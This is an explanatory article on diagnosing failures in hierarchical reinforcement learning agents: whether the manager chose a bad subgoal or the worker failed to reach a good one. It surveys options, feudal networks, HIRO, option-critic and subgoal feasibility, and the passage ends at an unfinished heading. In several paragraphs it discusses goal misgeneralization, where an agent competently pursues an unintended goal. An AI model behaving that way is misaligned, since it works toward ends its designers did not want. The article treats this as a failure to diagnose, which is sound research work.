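# Tracing Subgoal Errors to a Module in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Agents

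## How hierarchical agents divide the work

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds the agent in levels, usually two, that make decisions at different speeds. A high-level policy, or manager, picks an intermediate target, called a subgoal, every so often. A low-level policy, or worker, picks every movement to try to reach the current subgoal.

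Researchers mostly adopt the split to make long tasks learnable, but it may also make a failing agent easier to repair. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare the parts of a hierarchical agent to functions in a computer program, which a programmer can debug one at a time. Once a task is divided into segments, they point out, it is easier to see whether the agent completed a given segment, and so where to look for the mistake. An engineer could then retrain the manager if it chose a bad subgoal, or the worker if it failed to reach a good one. How well this works depends on what passes between the two modules, which varies a lot between designs.

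In a toy task, an agent on a grid must fetch a key, open a locked door and leave through an exit behind it. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no other reward. The agent's policy maps each state (where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open) to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a state from which the agent will reach the exit on its tenth move has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the agent will reach the exit on its thirtieth move, the value is about 0.05. Picking up the key therefore leads to a state of higher value, even though the agent gets no reward for the key itself.

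The training distribution is the range of situations the agent practises on and how often each one occurs. If every practice layout has one key and one door, the agent has no direct experience of a layout with two keys. What it does there depends on how its learned behaviour carries over.

### What passes between the modules

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the options framework, which is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary. An option has three parts: an initiation set I, the states where it can start; a policy π, which chooses actions while it runs; and a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of an option for opening a door, the policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, the termination condition ends the option once the door is open, and the initiation set contains only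 states with a door. A further policy, μ, acts as the manager. It selects one of the options available in the current state, then chooses again when that option stops and returns control.

Those three parts don't specify an option's goal. Sutton and colleagues add that separately, near the end of the paper, by assigning a subgoal value g(s) to each state in which the option may stop. In their grid of rooms, the hallway that an option should reach gets +1, while the wrong hallway and everything else outside the room get 0. The learning algorithm can then use these values to improve the option's policy, and an investigator can use them to judge a run. Without g, the investigator could only check whether the option had stopped, which is a poor sign of success. In another of their examples, a docking routine for a mobile robot stops when the robot has docked, but also when the battery charger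 is out of sight. Some options time out. Sutton and colleagues take the subgoals themselves as given.

Feudal reinforcement learning is older, and in it the manager controls the worker's reward. In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), the test maze is divided into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for each region at each level. A manager's command is either a compass direction (for example, move to the next region north) or an instruction to search for the goal inside the current region. The command becomes part of the state that the level below uses to make its own choice.

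Two principles govern what passes between levels. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the module below it for carrying out a command, whether or not the command was useful. That module is therefore rewarded for reaching a useless subgoal and gets nothing for missing its subgoal, even if the miss happens to achieve the manager's own goal. Under information hiding, each level gets only the information its own choices require. The manager works from a coarse map, the module below it has no information about the larger task the command serves, and the level above has none about the choices the manager made along the way. A manager still needs a criterion for when a command is complete and a rough measure of the effort it took.

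Reward hiding is the useful principle for assigning blame because it gives the worker a standard separate from success at the whole task. Dayan and Hinton note that the lower levels can become quite competent before the agent has ever satisfied the top-level goal. A manager also updates its estimates only from moves on which every level below did as commanded, so it does not learn from commands that were not carried out. However, workers have to learn to satisfy every command, sensible or not, and on a 32 × 32 maze the feudal agent started out slower than a standard one before overtaking it.

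In a goal-conditioned hierarchy the subgoal is a description of a future state, and one worker accepts any such description as an extra input. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind called HIRO and tested it on simulated four-legged robots that had to push a block aside, or use one as a bridge, to reach a target. Every c steps the manager reads the state sₜ and outputs a vector gₜ, the requested change, so the target is sₜ + gₜ. Between those decisions a fixed formula keeps the target in place while the robot moves:

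gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

The worker's reward at each step is minus the distance that remains:

rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

If an agent at (2, 3) has the subgoal (4, 0), its target is (6, 3). After one step to the right, the agent is at (3, 3), the subgoal becomes (3, 0), and the worker's reward is −3. The manager learns from the environment's reward, summed over the c steps.

Earlier goal-setting systems encoded subgoals in a learned internal representation. HIRO expresses them as raw observations, so a person can read a subgoal directly as a position and a posture. But the worker keeps changing during training, so the same subgoal can later lead to different movements. Nachum and colleagues therefore replace the subgoals in old records. For each record, the algorithm tries ten candidate subgoals and keeps the one under which the current worker would most probably have taken the recorded actions.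 The effect of a subgoal thus depends on the worker that receives it, which suggests that faults in the two modules need not be independent.

### One cycle and two failures

In the key-and-door task, the manager first reads the state (no key in hand, door shut) and outputs the subgoal "key". The worker reads the same state plus the subgoal and outputs a move, such as one square left. The environment updates, and a stopping rule checks whether the agent holds the key or has run out of steps for this subgoal. If neither is true, the worker moves again under the same subgoal and the manager does nothing. Otherwise, control returns to the manager, which reads the new state and outputs "door", and later "exit". The final reward of 1 counts towards the manager's score, while the worker's score depends on each subgoal separately.

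Naming subgoals after objects is a convenience. An options agent would select a fetch-the-key option, a feudal manager would command a move into the region that contains the key, and HIRO would output the displacement from the agent to the key's square and choose again only after the c steps had passed.

In a modified layout, a second key that opens nothing sits in an alcove well off the route to the door, and the episode ends after 40 moves. In one run, the agent picks up the right key, but the manager then sets the second key as the subgoal, and the worker reaches it just as time runs out. In another run, the manager correctly sets the door as the subgoal, but the worker turns into the same alcove and pushes against the side wall until the episode ends.

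Both runs score 0, with the door shut and the agent in nearly the same final position. They are hard to tell apart from the score and final frame alone, but a log of the subgoals shows the difference immediately. In the run with the second key, the manager made a selection error by choosing a worse subgoal than one that was available. In the run that ended against the wall, the worker made an execution error by failing to reach the door when a competent worker could have reached it from there. Retraining the worker would not fix the selection error.

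### Wrong goal or lost ability

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for agents without a manager, between two ways they can score badly outside their training distribution. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. In capability misgeneralization, it no longer does anything sensible. The first demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They counted this as goal misgeneralization, and counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability. They think a wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a capable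 agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only risks accidents.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization, which compares two explanations of the path an agent took. The "agent" explanation is that the path came from something pursuing a reward function, and the "device" explanation is that it came from a policy that optimizes nothing. The test calculates the path's probability under each explanation by averaging over many candidate reward functions for the first and many candidate policies for the second. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low in the new conditions and the agent explanation is, on average, the more probable one. In a small gridworld, the test classified the cases correctly. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location was goal-directed,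 and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when the start position moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down.

A simpler method can be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds two measurements to the true score: performance on levels that do not distinguish the intended goal from a suspected substitute, and performance as measured by the substitute. If an agent does well on both but badly on the true goal, incompetence is an unlikely explanation.

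*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) draws the same contrast, between an agent that gets stuck and one that competently follows the wrong partner, and stresses that an agent can end up with an undesired goal even when its designers specified the task correctly. It matters which failure occurred because the two need different repairs. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model would normally help, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, improving the worker would make it fetch the useless key more reliably.

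One of the failed runs seems to be a goal failure and the other a capability failure. On the trip to the second key, the agent competently pursues something nobody wanted. In the alcove, the agent is stuck in the sense that the CoinRun experiment counts as a capability failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to agents that set their own targets, where goal misgeneralization concerns whether the targets are valid and capability misgeneralization concerns how competently the agent reaches them.

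These labels are tentative, however. Both apply only to behaviour in new conditions, so if the manager also chased spare keys on familiar training layouts, that would be ordinary bad training and neither label would fit. The manager might also name the second key because it wrongly predicts that this key opens the door, which looks more like incompetence than a wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that to evaluate a target, an agent has to estimate whether and how it could get there. That estimate draws on knowledge of the agent's own capabilities and can fail in new conditions, so a manager that names the door when its worker cannot reach it may have made a mistake too.

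The first question is whether, when a hierarchical agent fails, an investigator can assign the error to one module by a procedure that someone else could repeat. The second is whether we can learn anything from the answer about a monolithic network, in which a single network maps observations to actions with no designed boundary between choosing a subgoal and carrying it out. Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy lies in how an agent defines and learns its behaviour, whatever the architecture, so options or goals may be implicit in one network's parameters. Ngo and colleagues likewise allow that a single network could plan towards goals it represents internally, and they say it is an open question to what extent existing networks do so. Even if such a network does contain subgoals, there is no log of them for an investigator to read.

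## Checking that the subgoal controls the worker

A log of subgoals is useful evidence only if the subgoals affected what the agent did. Suppose the worker in the key-and-door task has learned to walk to the nearest key it does not yet hold, whatever subgoal it receives. In the run where the agent fetched the useless second key, the log would still show "second key", and the manager would appear to have made a selection error. But the agent would have gone to the same place if the manager had output "door", so retraining the manager would change the log but not the agent's behavior.

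An investigator can identify a selection or execution error only if the subgoal also has a fixed meaning, whether a state, a set of states or a direction of travel. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow a robot's decisions at the level of skills such as "reach the stairs", and correct them there. That works only if choosing "reach the stairs" causes the robot to go to the stairs. An investigator should therefore check that the subgoal controls behaviour before classifying any failure.

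### A manager that learns directions

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes FuN, a neural-network version of the feudal scheme that was tested on Atari games and 3D mazes. The manager and worker both read the screen through a shared network. The manager converts the result into an internal state s(t), a list of numbers, and outputs a goal g(t), a direction in the space of those numbers. The worker combines the most recent goals with its own reading of the screen to give each action a probability.

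Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that training such a system as one piece, the obvious approach, would deprive the manager's goals of meaning and make them "just internal latent variables". The training algorithm would calculate how a small change in each parameter affects the reward (the gradient) and pass that signal back through the worker's actions into the goals. The goals would then take whatever values helped the worker choose actions, and nothing would tie those values to a direction of travel.

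Their remedy is to block the worker's gradient and train the manager separately, on the environment's reward:

∇g(t) = A(t) · ∇θ cos( s(t+c) − s(t), g(t) )

Here θ stands for the manager's parameters and c for its horizon, which was ten steps in most of the experiments. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The advantage, A(t), is the return the agent got minus the return the manager had predicted. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved over the next c steps if the return was higher than predicted, and away from that direction if it was lower.

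The worker gets a reward of its own for having moved in the directions of the last c goals:

r(t) = (1/c) · Σ cos( s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i) ), summed over i = 1 to c

If a goal is (1, 0) and the state has since moved by (3, 4), that term is 0.6. A move of (6, 8) also gives 0.6, because the term depends only on the direction of the move, and a move of (−3, 4) gives −0.6.

The manager's update rule depends on the worker following the manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that the rule is a correct policy gradient if the agent's movements follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around the goal direction, and they expect the worker's reward to bring this about over time. But the update uses the movement that occurred, whether or not the goal caused it. A manager could therefore learn to output directions in which the worker would have moved anyway, so agreement between goals and movements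 is not enough to show that the goals control the worker.

One safeguard built into the network is that the worker's preferences among actions depend on a linear function of the summed recent goals, with no constant term. The worker therefore cannot replace the goals with a fixed signal of its own, and reversing all the recent goals would reverse its ranking of the actions. This ensures that the goals have some influence, but not that the agent moves in the direction they specify. The safeguard also helps little if the manager outputs almost the same goal all the time.

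The worker can also get more reward by departing from its goal. FuN's worker maximizes R + αR′, where R is the return from the environment, R′ is the return from following goals and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Under reward hiding, it would receive only the reward for following goals. Suppose α is 0.5 and the manager points to the spare key when the door is already open and the exit is close. If following the goal gives R = 0 and R′ = 1, the total is 0.5. If leaving through the exit gives R = 1 and R′ = −0.5, the total is 0.75, so the worker learns to leave and the manager's bad choice never shows in the score. The same weighting can lead a worker to abandon a good subgoal for a small reward nearby.

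Designers have a practical reason to accept this. When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on R′ alone, the agent did worse than the full system. They also tested the arrangement they had warned about, in which the goals are trained through the worker and the worker gets no reward for following them. That agent did much worse than the full system but still worked to some degree, so an agent can play passably with goals that may mean nothing. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Khehra and Cini, 2023) allows either kind of reward for the lower levels of its design, so a reader can't tell from the word "feudal" which kind a given agent uses.

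### Options that collapse

Option-critic has no explicit subgoals. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) train the options' policies and termination conditions together with the manager, all to maximize the environment's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. They point out that subgoal methods optimize each option for its own reward and ignore its effect on the overall return, whereas option-critic takes that effect into account. Training every part on the overall return may well help the agent learn, but it also tends to make the hierarchy disappear.

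This happens because of how the options learn when to stop. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) the value of choosing again. Training makes stopping less likely where the advantage, Q(s, o) − V(s), is positive, and more likely where it is negative. If the manager always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q available, so the advantage is at most zero.

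Bacon and colleagues report that their options tended to shrink, which they say is expected because single actions are in theory enough to solve any task of this type. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the same explanation. In a paper on a parallel version of the system, Harb, Bacon and Precup say that options collapse to a single time step. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two ways options trained end to end degenerate: one option takes over the whole task, or the manager switches options at every step.

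Asking which module failed is pointless if one option does everything or if each option lasts only one step. In the first case, the manager has no real choice to get wrong, so every failure looks like an execution error. In the second, the manager in effect chooses every movement, so every failure looks like a selection error.

Bacon and colleagues counter the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to the advantage. If an option has a value of 0.500 and the best alternative has a value of 0.505, the advantage rises from −0.005 to +0.005, and the option continues. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar margin from a penalty, η, for each switch. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, a one-step option incurs the full η every step, while an option with κ = 0.9 incurs about 0.11η. The margin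 favors longer options but does not give them a subgoal to reach.

Options don't always collapse, and they can be easy to interpret. In a grid of four rooms, Bacon and colleagues found that options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the up button and the other for sequences that included the down button. The manager's choice clearly affects behaviour in Seaquest, but the "up" option has no stated success condition, so an investigator would have to supply one before calling any run an execution error.

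### Why hierarchy helps

A hierarchical agent can succeed where a flat one fails for reasons other than good guidance from its subgoals. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) found this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents, including HIRO, did well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

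The experimenters then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, drawing 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. If choosing among subgoals made the tasks easier to learn, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO. It performed about as well on three of the tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps. Flat agents that used summed rewards without HIRO's data failed. HIRO's advantage therefore seemed to come from the experience that its hierarchy collected.

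Two other methods used no hierarchy. Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy on the task and another to reach randomly generated goals, and switches between them at random while collecting data. Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task and picks one at random every so often. Each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these settings comes from better exploration.

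A good score is weak evidence that a manager is choosing well, since random goals can also help an agent explore during training. This doesn't show that HIRO's worker ignores its subgoals, because the worker is rewarded only for following them. The study also covers only a few designs, all with a fixed interval between the manager's decisions, and did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks. Separate networks for the two levels performed better than one network with several outputs, but whether the subgoal controls the worker still has to be tested separately.

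### Three checks

The most direct check is to change the subgoal and see whether the worker's actions change. An investigator takes a set of recorded states, shuffles the subgoals among them, and compares the worker's action probabilities before and after. One suitable measure is

D = ½ Σ | π(a | s, g) − π(a | s, g′) |, summed over all actions a

where g is the original subgoal and g′ the substitute. D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the worker would never take the same action under both. If the worker moves right with probability 0.9 and left with 0.1 when the subgoal is "door", but right with 0.2 and left with 0.8 when it is "key", D is 0.7.

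If D is near zero everywhere, the worker is ignoring the subgoal, and its failures should not be attributed to subgoal selection. If D is large, the subgoal influences the worker, though perhaps not in the intended way. The test needs pairs of subgoals that call for different actions. If the key and the door both lie to the left, for example, a competent worker should make the same first move for either. A substitute subgoal that never occurs in such a state during training may simply make the worker act erratically. Because FuN's worker sums about ten recent goals, replacing only the latest one would understate their influence.

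Holding the subgoal fixed shows its effect over a longer period. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the goals that the manager produced in Seaquest, then fed one of them to the worker for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air. In a water maze, goals held fixed for 200 steps also produced visibly different routes. These results are good evidence that FuN's goals affect behaviour, but they show where the agent went without measuring how closely it followed the direction each goal specified.

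For that, the investigator can tabulate commanded subgoals against the ones the agent reached. It is important to assign the commands at random, from the same set of starting states, and not to use the manager's own choices. Otherwise a manager that merely predicts the worker's movements would get a perfect table. With 100 commands of each kind, a hypothetical worker in the key-and-door task might produce these counts for the first object reached:

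| Commanded | Key | Second key | Door | None in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 88 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Second key | 4 | 81 | 3 | 12 |
| Door | 2 | 61 | 9 | 28 |

The commands for the two keys send the agent to the keys they name, but "door" usually sends it to the second key. A log entry of "door" followed by a trip to the alcove is therefore little evidence about the manager's judgement. The fault is more likely in the worker or in the way the system encodes "door". If all three rows were alike, the command would not be affecting the worker's behaviour. If "key" reliably led to the door and "door" to the key, the subgoals would control the worker but the investigator would have the labels wrong. If most counts fell in the last column, the worker might be unable to carry out the commands, or the time limit or stopping rule might be at fault.

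FuN's goals are directions, so the equivalent measure is the angle between the commanded direction and the agent's movement. In a related analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, Vezhnevets and colleagues matched each goal to the later state in the run that best fitted its direction. The matches clustered at useful places such as a ladder and a key, which suggests the goals are meaningful. However, the analysis considered only states the agent went on to visit, so it doesn't show whether the goals steered the agent or only predicted its path.

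The remaining check is to read the training code, which requires no runs. The code shows which losses (the quantities that training minimizes) shape the subgoal and what the worker is rewarded for. If the worker is rewarded only for reaching subgoals, as in HIRO, a miss is unlikely to be a trade-off against another reward. If the worker's reward combines subgoal and environment rewards, as in FuN, it may have learned to miss the subgoal to gain environment reward. If everything is trained on the environment's reward alone, as in option-critic, the subgoal has no guaranteed meaning, and the investigator has to establish one with the other two checks. The code shows only what training encouraged, and a worker trained to follow subgoals may still have failed to learn how.

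### Encodings that leave out the direction

A subgoal that is well defined for the manager can still reach the worker in a form the worker cannot use. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, called the mapping from observations to goals crucial and set out to bound how much reward an agent loses when this mapping is poor. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, identify a specific way the mapping can fail. They study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In these agents, a manager proposes a state some steps ahead, and a learned encoder compresses that state before passing it to the worker. A common method trains the encoder to help predict values, which here measure how far away the goal is.

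Their simplest example is an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step left or right. The value of a state s depends only on its distance to the goal g, |s − g|, so an encoder that outputs this distance preserves everything needed to predict value. But it encodes a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right as the same number, 1. The worker then receives the same input in two situations that require opposite actions, so training can't teach it which way to step.

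Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

where A is the best action, G the goal, S the current state and Z the encoded goal. The left-hand side is the information that the full goal would still add about the best action once the worker has the state and the encoding. In the example, if the two goals are equally likely, it is one bit. They prove that this quantity is a floor on the worker's error, measured as the divergence between its action probabilities and the best ones, and that preserving value does not guarantee that the floor is zero.

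In simulated tasks where a robot arm moves cubes, workers received correct subgoals taken from optimal trajectories, which ruled out mistakes by the manager. Workers with the value-trained encoding still succeeded much less often than workers whose encoding had been trained along with their own actions. The value function itself was reliable, as it nearly always rose along the path to the goal.

They also built a 4 × 4 grid with two movable cubes, small enough to calculate the information exactly. Success there correlated much more closely with an encoding's action-sufficiency than with how well it preserved value. An encoding that kept only the signs of the displacement, which gave the worker the direction but not the distance, tended to succeed, while one that kept only the exact value did badly.

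In the full hierarchical agents, the change of encoding made a large difference to the proportion of successful runs:

| Task | Encoding trained on values | Encoding trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Three cubes | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Four cubes | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Mixed-object scene | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Cube task from images | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Scene task from images | 0.23 | 0.53 |

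The first four rows are averages over eight training runs, and the image-based rows are averages over three. The gains were smaller on noisier data, where the rate for two cubes rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. A flat agent scored 0.69 on the two-cube task in the table, so hierarchy was not always the best choice.

A worker whose subgoal encoding gives only the distance to the target would look incompetent in the table of commanded and reached subgoals. In the shuffle test, it would respond to a change in distance but not to a move from left to right at the same distance. The encoder needs retraining, and calling this an execution error would be misleading because even a perfect worker would fail with that input.

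Passing the worker the full, uncompressed subgoal leaves out nothing, but agents that used it succeeded in only 27% of runs with two cubes and 23% with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes the subgoal harder for the manager to predict. They acknowledge that an encoding has to work for the manager as well as the worker, and that their guarantees assume better data than a fixed set of recordings may provide.

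Their preferred encoder learns through the worker's loss, which looks like the practice that Vezhnevets and colleagues warned against. But this encoder starts from a real future state in the recorded data, and the manager learns to predict the encoding of that state. The worker's gradient determines which details the encoding keeps, while the recording fixes which state the subgoal refers to. In the version of FuN that Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected, nothing fixes what the subgoal refers to. An investigator who reads the training code should therefore check whether something ties each subgoal to a state or a movement, as well as which path the gradient takes.

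## Deciding what counts as a wrong subgoal

Once an investigator has established that subgoals steer the worker, they then have to judge whether the manager picked a bad one. A subgoal that is excellent for a skilled worker can be poor for an unskilled one, so the investigator has to state which worker they are assuming.

Suppose a manager must choose between two routes, each worth nothing unless the agent completes it. Route A is worth 10, and the current worker completes it half the time. Route B is worth 8, and the current worker completes it 95% of the time.

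| Worker assumed | Route A | Route B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect worker | 10 | 8 | A |
| Present worker | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 | B |

Whichever route the manager picks, its choice is an error by one of the two standards. Route A is correct by the perfect-worker standard but gives up 2.6 by the present-worker standard, and route B is correct by the present-worker standard but gives up 2 by the perfect-worker standard.

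Both standards are reasonable, so others can check the claim that "the manager chose the wrong route" only if the investigator names the standard. A failed attempt at route A can also get two labels. It was a selection error by the present-worker standard, and it was also an execution error if a competent worker would have completed the route. The labels are compatible because either a different choice or a better worker would have helped.

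### Matching the standard to the purpose

An engineer who plans to retrain only the manager should use the present-worker standard. The retrained manager will have to work with the existing worker, and switching from A to B gains 2.6 immediately.

Training methods often build in this standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists subgoals that the worker cannot achieve as a practical difficulty of goal-conditioned hierarchies. As a remedy, it gives HIRO's relabelling of old subgoals to suit the current worker. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes a method that also stores the manager's failed attempts, cut off at the point of failure. These records separate the subgoals that the current worker reaches reliably from those it does not.

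The perfect-worker standard is more useful for repairing the worker. Under the present-worker standard, B is the right route and the worker nearly always completes it, so there seems to be little left to fix. Perfecting the worker on B would raise the agent's expected score only from 7.6 to 8, while perfecting it on A would raise the score to 10, provided the manager then chose A. A manager that has learned to avoid A also gives the worker little practice on it, so the 50% success rate may persist.

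To predict what the agent will do after the worker improves, the investigator needs to know how the manager chooses, as well as the values in the table. If the worker comes to complete A 90% of the time, A is worth 9 and B is still worth 7.6. (The routes are equal in value when the worker completes A 76% of the time.) A manager that always chose A because of the 10 at the end would go from wrong to right without changing, while one that had learned to prefer B would become wrong until it relearned. If the improvement is large, the perfect-worker standard is the better guide to which choice will be right.

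*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares two versions of Skipper, an agent that plans a path through intermediate targets and then sends its worker to the next one. One version planned normally, and the other always set the task's final goal as its target. The planning version learned faster, but the other caught up later in training, as its worker slowly learned to travel longer distances. Setting the final goal straight away was a bad choice at first, but it did much less harm once the worker had improved.

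### Feasibility depends on three things

Both standards rely on how likely the worker is to reach a subgoal. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*, studied agents that set themselves impossible targets. A later version of the paper, *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2025), gives a formal definition of feasibility:

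p( D_π(s, g) ≤ τ ) = Σ p( D_π(s, g) = t ), summed over t = 1 to τ

Here D_π(s, g) is the number of steps the agent takes to first satisfy target g if it starts in state s and follows policy π, and τ is the time limit. A yes-or-no function, h, determines whether a state satisfies the target, so one target can stand for a set of states.

Suppose a worker reaches the door in three steps with probability 0.2, in four with probability 0.3 and in nine with probability 0.1, and otherwise never gets there. The feasibility of the subgoal "door" is 0.5 with a limit of five steps and 0.6 with a limit of ten.

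Zhao and colleagues stress that feasibility depends on the state, the policy and the target together. A subgoal can only be called feasible for a given worker in a given state. In the run where the worker got stuck in the alcove, "door" may have had a feasibility near 0 for that worker and near 1 for a competent one on the same square. The manager's log would be identical in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues show that removing the impossible states from a target that covers several states doesn't change whether the target is feasible, so a target is infeasible only if every state in it is impossible. For example, "stand next to the door" is a feasible subgoal even if there is lava on one side of the door.

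They call a target feasible if the probability is above zero. This threshold is sensible for finding targets that the agent can never reach, but routes A and B would both pass. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) uses a stricter threshold, calling a subgoal (1 − ε)-controllable if the learned policy attains it with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, route B passes and route A fails.

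However, any cut-off discards information needed to compare routes. If route A were worth 20, it would be the better choice for the current worker even at 50%. An investigator looking for selection errors should keep the probability itself and use a cut-off only to screen out hopeless targets.

### What a target is worth

Feasibility alone does not make a target good, since the agent may be able to reach plenty of useless places. Zhao and colleagues define the value of a target as

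U = r + γ^min(D, τ) · V_μ(s_end)

The commitment to a target ends after min(D, τ) steps, either because the agent has reached it or because time has run out. The first term, r, is the discounted reward the agent collects along the way. The factor γ^min(D, τ) discounts everything that comes later, so reaching the target slowly lowers the value. The agent is in state s_end when the commitment ends, and V_μ(s_end) is the value of continuing from there under a policy μ, which in a hierarchical agent includes the manager's later choices. D and s_end can vary between attempts, so comparing two targets means comparing their average U.

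In the key-and-door task with γ = 0.9, suppose the worker reaches the key in four moves and would then reach the exit on its tenth move from there. It gets no reward on the way to the key, so U = 0 + 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁹, or about 0.25. Suppose instead that the worker misses the key, and when it reaches the ten-step limit it is at a square from which it would reach the exit on its twentieth move. Then U = 0.9¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.05. If each outcome happens half the time, the subgoal "key" is worth about 0.15.

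The last term refers to the state where the agent ends up, which may not be the target. The example of the two routes assumed that an incomplete route was worth nothing. If a failed attempt at A still left the agent somewhere worth 6, A would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 with the present worker. That is more than the 7.6 for B, so the manager would have been right to choose A.

An unreachable target is not always a selection error. A target inside the wall just behind the exit has zero feasibility, but a worker heading for it might walk through the exit and finish the task.

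The investigator also has to specify μ, the policy assumed to make the later choices. Suppose that once the manager has the right key, it always pursues a useless second key and runs out of time. If μ is the manager's own policy, V_μ is zero after the agent picks up the right key, so "key" looks no better than standing still. To find the faulty decision, the investigator should assume good choices afterwards, which shows that the error is "second key" and not "key". The manager's actual policy should be used when the aim is to predict the agent's score.

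Planning goes wrong if the agent calculates V_μ at a target it will never reach. According to Zhao and colleagues, many planning agents make this mistake by design because they treat any state they can generate as one they can reach. The imagined state may be right beside the goal and have a very high value, which makes the plan look excellent.

### Targets that no worker could reach

Zhao and colleagues built a small task, SwordShieldMonster, in which an investigator can tell exactly which targets are possible. The agent moves around a grid scattered with lava and earns the task's only reward by collecting a sword and a shield and then reaching a monster. The episode ends without reward if the agent steps on lava or reaches the monster without both items. A safe path always exists.

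The agent cannot put an item down once it has picked it up. The states therefore fall into four groups, according to whether the agent holds neither item, only the sword, only the shield or both, and some moves between the groups are impossible. This gives three classes of target:

| Class | Definition | Example | Possible misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Some policy can get there from the current state | A square near the shield, while the agent holds only the sword | The agent rates it unreachable and turns to something riskier |
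| Never reachable | No policy can get there from any state | A grid with no agent in it, or with the agent walled in by lava | The agent rates it reachable |
| Unreachable from here | A real state of the task, but no policy can get there from the current one | A square where the agent holds nothing, after it has picked up the sword | The agent rates it reachable |

These classes depend on whether any policy could reach the target, whereas the feasibility formula depends on what a particular policy does. If a target is in either of the unreachable classes, even a perfect worker would miss it, so the miss is not an execution error. If the target is reachable but the present worker always misses it, the two standards can give different results, as they did for route A.

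Dynamic programming gives the right answers. It starts from the states that satisfy the target and works outwards, calculating each state's distance to the target from its neighbours' distances, and repeats until the distances stop changing. It needs the full rules of the task and a fairly small number of states. Zhao and colleagues say researchers have largely neglected failures of this kind because most environments provide no such ground truth to check against.

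In one illustration, an agent that already holds both items picks a target in which it holds neither. The target square looks close to both the agent and the monster, so the agent plans to go through it as a shortcut. No worker could carry out that plan, but the target would look ordinary in a log that recorded only the square's coordinates.

### Proposing a target and rating it reachable

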